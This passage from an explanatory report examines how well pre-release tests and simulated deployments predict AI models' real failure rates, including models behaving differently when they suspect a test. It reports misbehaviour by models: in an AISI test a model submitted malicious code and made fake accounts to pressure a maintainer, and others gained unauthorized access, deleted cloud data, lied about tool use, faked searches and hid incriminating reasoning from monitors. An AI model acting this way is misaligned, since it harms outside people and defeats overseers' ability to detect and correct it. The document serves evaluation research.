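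The gap is zero if the model behaves the same in both cases, however good it is at recognizing tests.

Suppose the chat model classifies 99% of its developers' prompts and 5% of users' prompts as tests. It never fails on prompts it classifies as tests, and it fails on 1% of the others. Then R_eval is 0.01%, and the model has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 test prompts without a failure. The certified limit of 0.30% is correct for R_eval, but R_dep is 0.95%, or 9,500 unsafe responses a day. A test of 1,000 replayed conversations would almost certainly produce at least one failure, as long as the model classified only about 5% of them as tests.

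Most published measurements concern a_eval and a_dep. For example, Singh and Chaudhary report that rewriting prompts and altering activations together produced a "behavioral flip" in 70.6% of cases. The flip was a change in the model's answer to whether a prompt was an evaluation or a deployment, so the experiment gives no information about f_real − f_test.

To measure that difference, researchers have to change the model's belief while keeping the task the same. One approach is steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations. Heidari and colleagues used steering to make models mention evaluation more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They did not measure whether the models became safer.

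In other experiments, strengthening or suppressing activations linked to evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. Li and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 and Anthropic's system cards (its published reports on model tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Such experiments give better evidence than a correlation between awareness and behaviour, because a suspicious-looking scenario may be unusual in other ways that affect the model. But steering activations this way can also damage a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some steering strengths. A fair test therefore needs a comparison in which researchers add an equally strong but unrelated pattern to the activations.

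System cards also contain evidence of this problem. Li and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's explicit awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that the results would not be reliable. Williams and colleagues found that monitors judged awareness to affect GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. The monitors relied on the model's written reasoning, and their judgements do not show what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

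Detecting a small difference in failure rates requires many prompts. If the chat model's failure rate were 0.1% on prompts that looked like tests and 0.5% on otherwise identical prompts that looked real, its developers would need about 2,900 prompts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to make the realistic prompts convincing, because if the model recognized both kinds as tests, the experiment would find no difference.

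### The replay of AISI's cybersecurity incident

A model's beliefs about its situation became unusually important when a test went wrong in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing models' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

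The model may have acted as it did because it thought everyone involved was fictional. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, as of August, the institute did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real. If the model acted only because it believed the scenario was a simulation, it could fail much more often in tests than in deployment.

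AISI then replayed the incident in a simulated copy of the original environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI reported that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

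This is a direct attempt to measure f_real − f_test, and the difference appears to be small for this behaviour. The evidence is weaker because the replay was a simulation and the model may not have believed what it was told about the target, but the results still make it hard to dismiss the original attack as a reaction to an artificial test. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar patterns in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

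Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also more often mentioned being tested, which makes their results harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement. Either would lower the attack rate in the replay, but only better training would lower it by as much in deployment. To determine which explanation is right, evaluators would need to remove the cues that the newer models noticed, or suppress the models' test awareness, and see whether the models attacked more often.

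The opposite mistake has also happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A model that was careful only outside simulations would have had good reason to believe that it could do no harm. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

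## How well have pre-release measurements predicted deployed failure rates?

A developer can find the actual gap between R_eval and R_dep, which the bounds do not give, by forecasting a failure rate before release and then measuring the same rate on real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation tries to make D_eval resemble D_dep instead of bounding the distance between them. It samples user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model and cuts each conversation off after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge counts the known kinds. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same judge labels a sample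 of the new model's real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, which left three releases to forecast. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

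Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They converted scores on these prompts into rates by fitting a straight line for each category to the logarithms of three earlier models' scores and deployed rates, which is very few points for fitting a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 11.4.

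### How blind the GPT-5.4 forecasts were

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, around the time of release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. The outcomes came from March 12 to 26, and nobody on the team looked at them until April 21. The forecasts in the main analysis were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not all of them predated the release.

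After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation look better by comparison. One had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

| Version of the analysis | Simulation better than no change | Simulation better than difficult prompts |
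|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, the difference between their scores in each category would be equally likely to favour either. The test therefore reverses the signs of these differences in every possible combination, and the p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does. Williams and colleagues caution against treating the final p = 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

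### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the simulations predicted all four correctly.

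The difficult prompts were wrong in six cases. Three of these concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not predict any change. The simulation was right in five cases where the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the cases were independent and the methods equally good, the chance that all five would favor the simulation would be 1 in 32. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but 13 cases are too few to estimate its size. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times.

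### Predicting the rate itself

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong. These are some of the best and worst, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
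| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all three releases. The median error is also 1.5-fold for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the same as from assuming that rates would not change. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and measured rates, but it is that high largely because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming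 no change.

The registered test penalised forecasts for assigning low probability to the observed outcomes. In each category, a forecast's average penalty exceeds a perfect forecast's by kl(measured rate‖forecast), the same binary KL that appears in the held-out bounds. When forecasts are wrong by the same ratio, this excess is roughly proportional to how common the behaviour is, so a few common behaviours decided the result. The simulation's score gained most on lying about tools and lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Even with calculator hacking excluded, the simulation would have scored slightly worse than a forecast of no change.

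The simulation's forecast was closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But selecting the categories that changed most puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, and developers cannot know before release which categories those will be. They can only see where the simulation predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, eight of the simulation's forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of the eight predicted the right direction, and four were closer to the outcome than the no-change forecast.

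All five errors of more than twofold were underestimates, the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast. An upper confidence limit would not have provided enough protection. If each forecast came from about 200,000 simulated replies, matching the GPT-5.2 sample, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit would have been below the measured rate in nine of the 20 categories, though only by a few percent in two of them. Without distribution shift, the expected number of such failures would be at most about one.

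### Could sampling error explain the 21-fold miss?

The calculator-hacking forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies. If the simulated rate had equaled the measured rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the sample would have contained about 70 cases on average, and the chance of three or fewer would have been about one in 10²⁶. The 95% upper limit for three cases is 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the measured rate.

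Sampling error cannot explain the miss, whatever the exact sample size, and a larger simulation would have produced the same miss. Williams and colleagues added half a case to each count to avoid forecasts of zero, so the smallest sample that could produce a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 is about 29,000 replies with no cases. If the true rate were 35.2 per 100,000, only about one in 30,000 samples of that size would contain no cases. The measured rate of 35.2 corresponds to about 246 cases in 700,000 conversations, which gives a standard error of only about 6%.

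Chance matters more for rarer behaviours. The forecast for replies that reinforce delusions or similar beliefs was 3.1 per 100,000, or about six cases, and the measured rate was 5.2 per 100,000. Sampling error alone could explain that difference.

### Changed prompts and an unfaithful test environment

After release, Williams and colleagues could separate two causes of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to measured rate is then a product of two ratios:

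forecast / measured = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / measured).

GPT-5.4 writes the replies in both replays, so the first ratio shows the effect of users' prompts changing between releases. For the second ratio, the conversations come from the same deployment, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from the test environment not faithfully reproducing deployment.

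The largest errors came from copying the environment imperfectly. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking the imperfect copy must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. A behaviour that depends on a browser tool could plausibly be sensitive to such differences.

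Both causes can be forms of distribution shift, because a prompt includes the developer's standing instructions and tool output as well as the user's words. But engineers can improve only the test environment, since they cannot control what users will ask next month. That makes the 2.5-fold figure encouraging, although it comes from a single release in which the product changed only gradually.

Developers can measure the environment's error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be sampling noise, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large.

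OpenAI also began comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, rather than its measured one, so that any error the two simulations share cancels out. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, an increase from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. A rough test of this approach, using the earlier study's numbers, is to multiply GPT-5.2's measured rate in each of nine disallowed-content categories by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's. This reduces the typical (geometric mean) error of the GPT-5.4 forecasts from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold, compared with 1.6-fold if one assumes that rates don't change. The improvement is small, and the method fails if the simulated environment distorts the two models' behaviour differently.

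### Failure rates that change from week to week

Deployed failure rates are harder to predict when they change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the median week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, although the change between models was larger for the categories that varied most.

Besides the prompts, OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during these deployments may also have caused some of the variation, and some of it must be noise. The GPT-5.2 sample covers a little over seven weeks, with about 27,000 conversations a week. A behaviour that occurs in ten of every 100,000 conversations would appear about three times in an average week, so its weekly rate could easily double by chance.

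These results still matter for anyone using a single figure for R_dep. The GPT-5.4 outcomes cover two weeks, starting a week after release, and a forecast accurate then could be wrong two months later. Williams and colleagues drew old conversations from a long period, which can even out seasonal changes. Their GPT-5.2 sample ended on January 31, more than a month before GPT-5.4's release, and they later concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

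### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection contains chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the mean prediction error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

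A 2.44-fold average error is surprisingly small for conversations that are two to three years out of date, but individual errors varied widely. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories, and 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in deployment.

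Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to tool use, including fabricated facts and false claims to have finished work, as for the rest. This ratio is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that Sheahan and Carroll report for all eight misalignment categories, unless a few extreme misses dominate the ratio. Larger errors in the tool-use categories are plausible in any case, because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting, leaving little opportunity for failures that arise during long tasks.

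Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge uses to identify deception. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding this reasoning raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for overstated certainty roughly tripled.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare different companies' models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may capture a general tendency that extends to serious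 situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. Neither explanation establishes that either method predicts deployed failure rates for other companies' models, because nobody compared those models' scores with their real traffic.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Testing an unreleased coding agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions with simulated tools. With access to the original session, the simulator can reproduce temporary faults, which often provoke misbehaviour. This access helps less when the new model's approach is very different from the old one's.

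One study used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. This checks the replay environment, but not whether the method can forecast a new model's behaviour.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the same kind of replay predicted that GPT-5.5 would show slightly more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted an increase in more serious actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and monitoring of employees' real use later showed an increase of similar size. This is the closest thing to a successful forecast for coding agents, but OpenAI did not publish a numerical comparison, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The simulated sessions were also easier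 to tell from real ones than in the earlier study. A GPT-5.6 Sol detector mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, compared with almost 50% for the earlier GPT-5.4 detector, either because the simulation was worse or because the newer detector was better at finding its flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, there could be fewer flags partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

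### A short public record

GPT-5.4 is the only release for which OpenAI has published both outcome-blind forecasts and a full set of measured rates. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the outcomes. A developer that keeps improving its method can therefore end up without a track record, unless it keeps the old version running long enough to check that version's forecasts.

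For harassment, the published GPT-5.4 forecast was closer to the measured rate than the forecast from the improved simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. The improved simulation lowered the forecast to 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4. OpenAI used the original estimates mainly to check for large increases, and an error of this size might be acceptable for that purpose.

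Other developers do not appear to have published comparable forecasts and outcomes, and independent evaluators generally lack the traffic data to check their own forecasts. The study has also received little public criticism. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the forecasts got the direction of change right in 92% of cases (12 of 13), but did not mention that they failed to beat the no-change forecast.

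### Rare catastrophes, new uses and judge errors

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the chat model with a million prompts a day would average five failures a day, while a simulation of 200,000 replies would have a 37% chance of containing none. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but this does not help if the old conversations include none in which the new model could fail.

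New kinds of misbehaviour are hard to find even when they are more common. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate above about 0.003%, and their audit found none. That threshold, equivalent to 20 expected cases in 700,000 conversations, depends on assuming that the audit never misses a behaviour with at least ten cases and that there are at most ten new kinds. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was relatively common.

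An experiment with OpenAI's monitor for coding agents suggests that new behaviours may receive too little attention even when the monitor detects them. Researchers removed the description of one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it gave the higher rating that usually triggers human review to fewer than half. OpenAI says it is adding further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

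Old conversations do not cover the new uses of a model. A model that has a new tool or can work unattended for days will attract tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents of this kind, and concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match real tasks in distribution and length. Deployment simulation usually generates only one reply, so it can miss failures that develop over several turns. However, preliminary experiments that simulated several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

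Judge errors are easy to overlook because the same judge measures both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all harmful replies in both, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice the measured rate. False alarms matter just as much for rare behaviours. The measured rate of extremism was 4.6 per 100,000, and a judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 22,000 would produce that rate even if there were no extremism at all. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms for fabricated facts with GPT-5.5, and traced a worse score for hate on the difficult prompts to translation requests that did not break its rules. Comparing forecasts with later traffic cannot reveal errors that affect both equally, so developers also need people to label a random sample of the replies.
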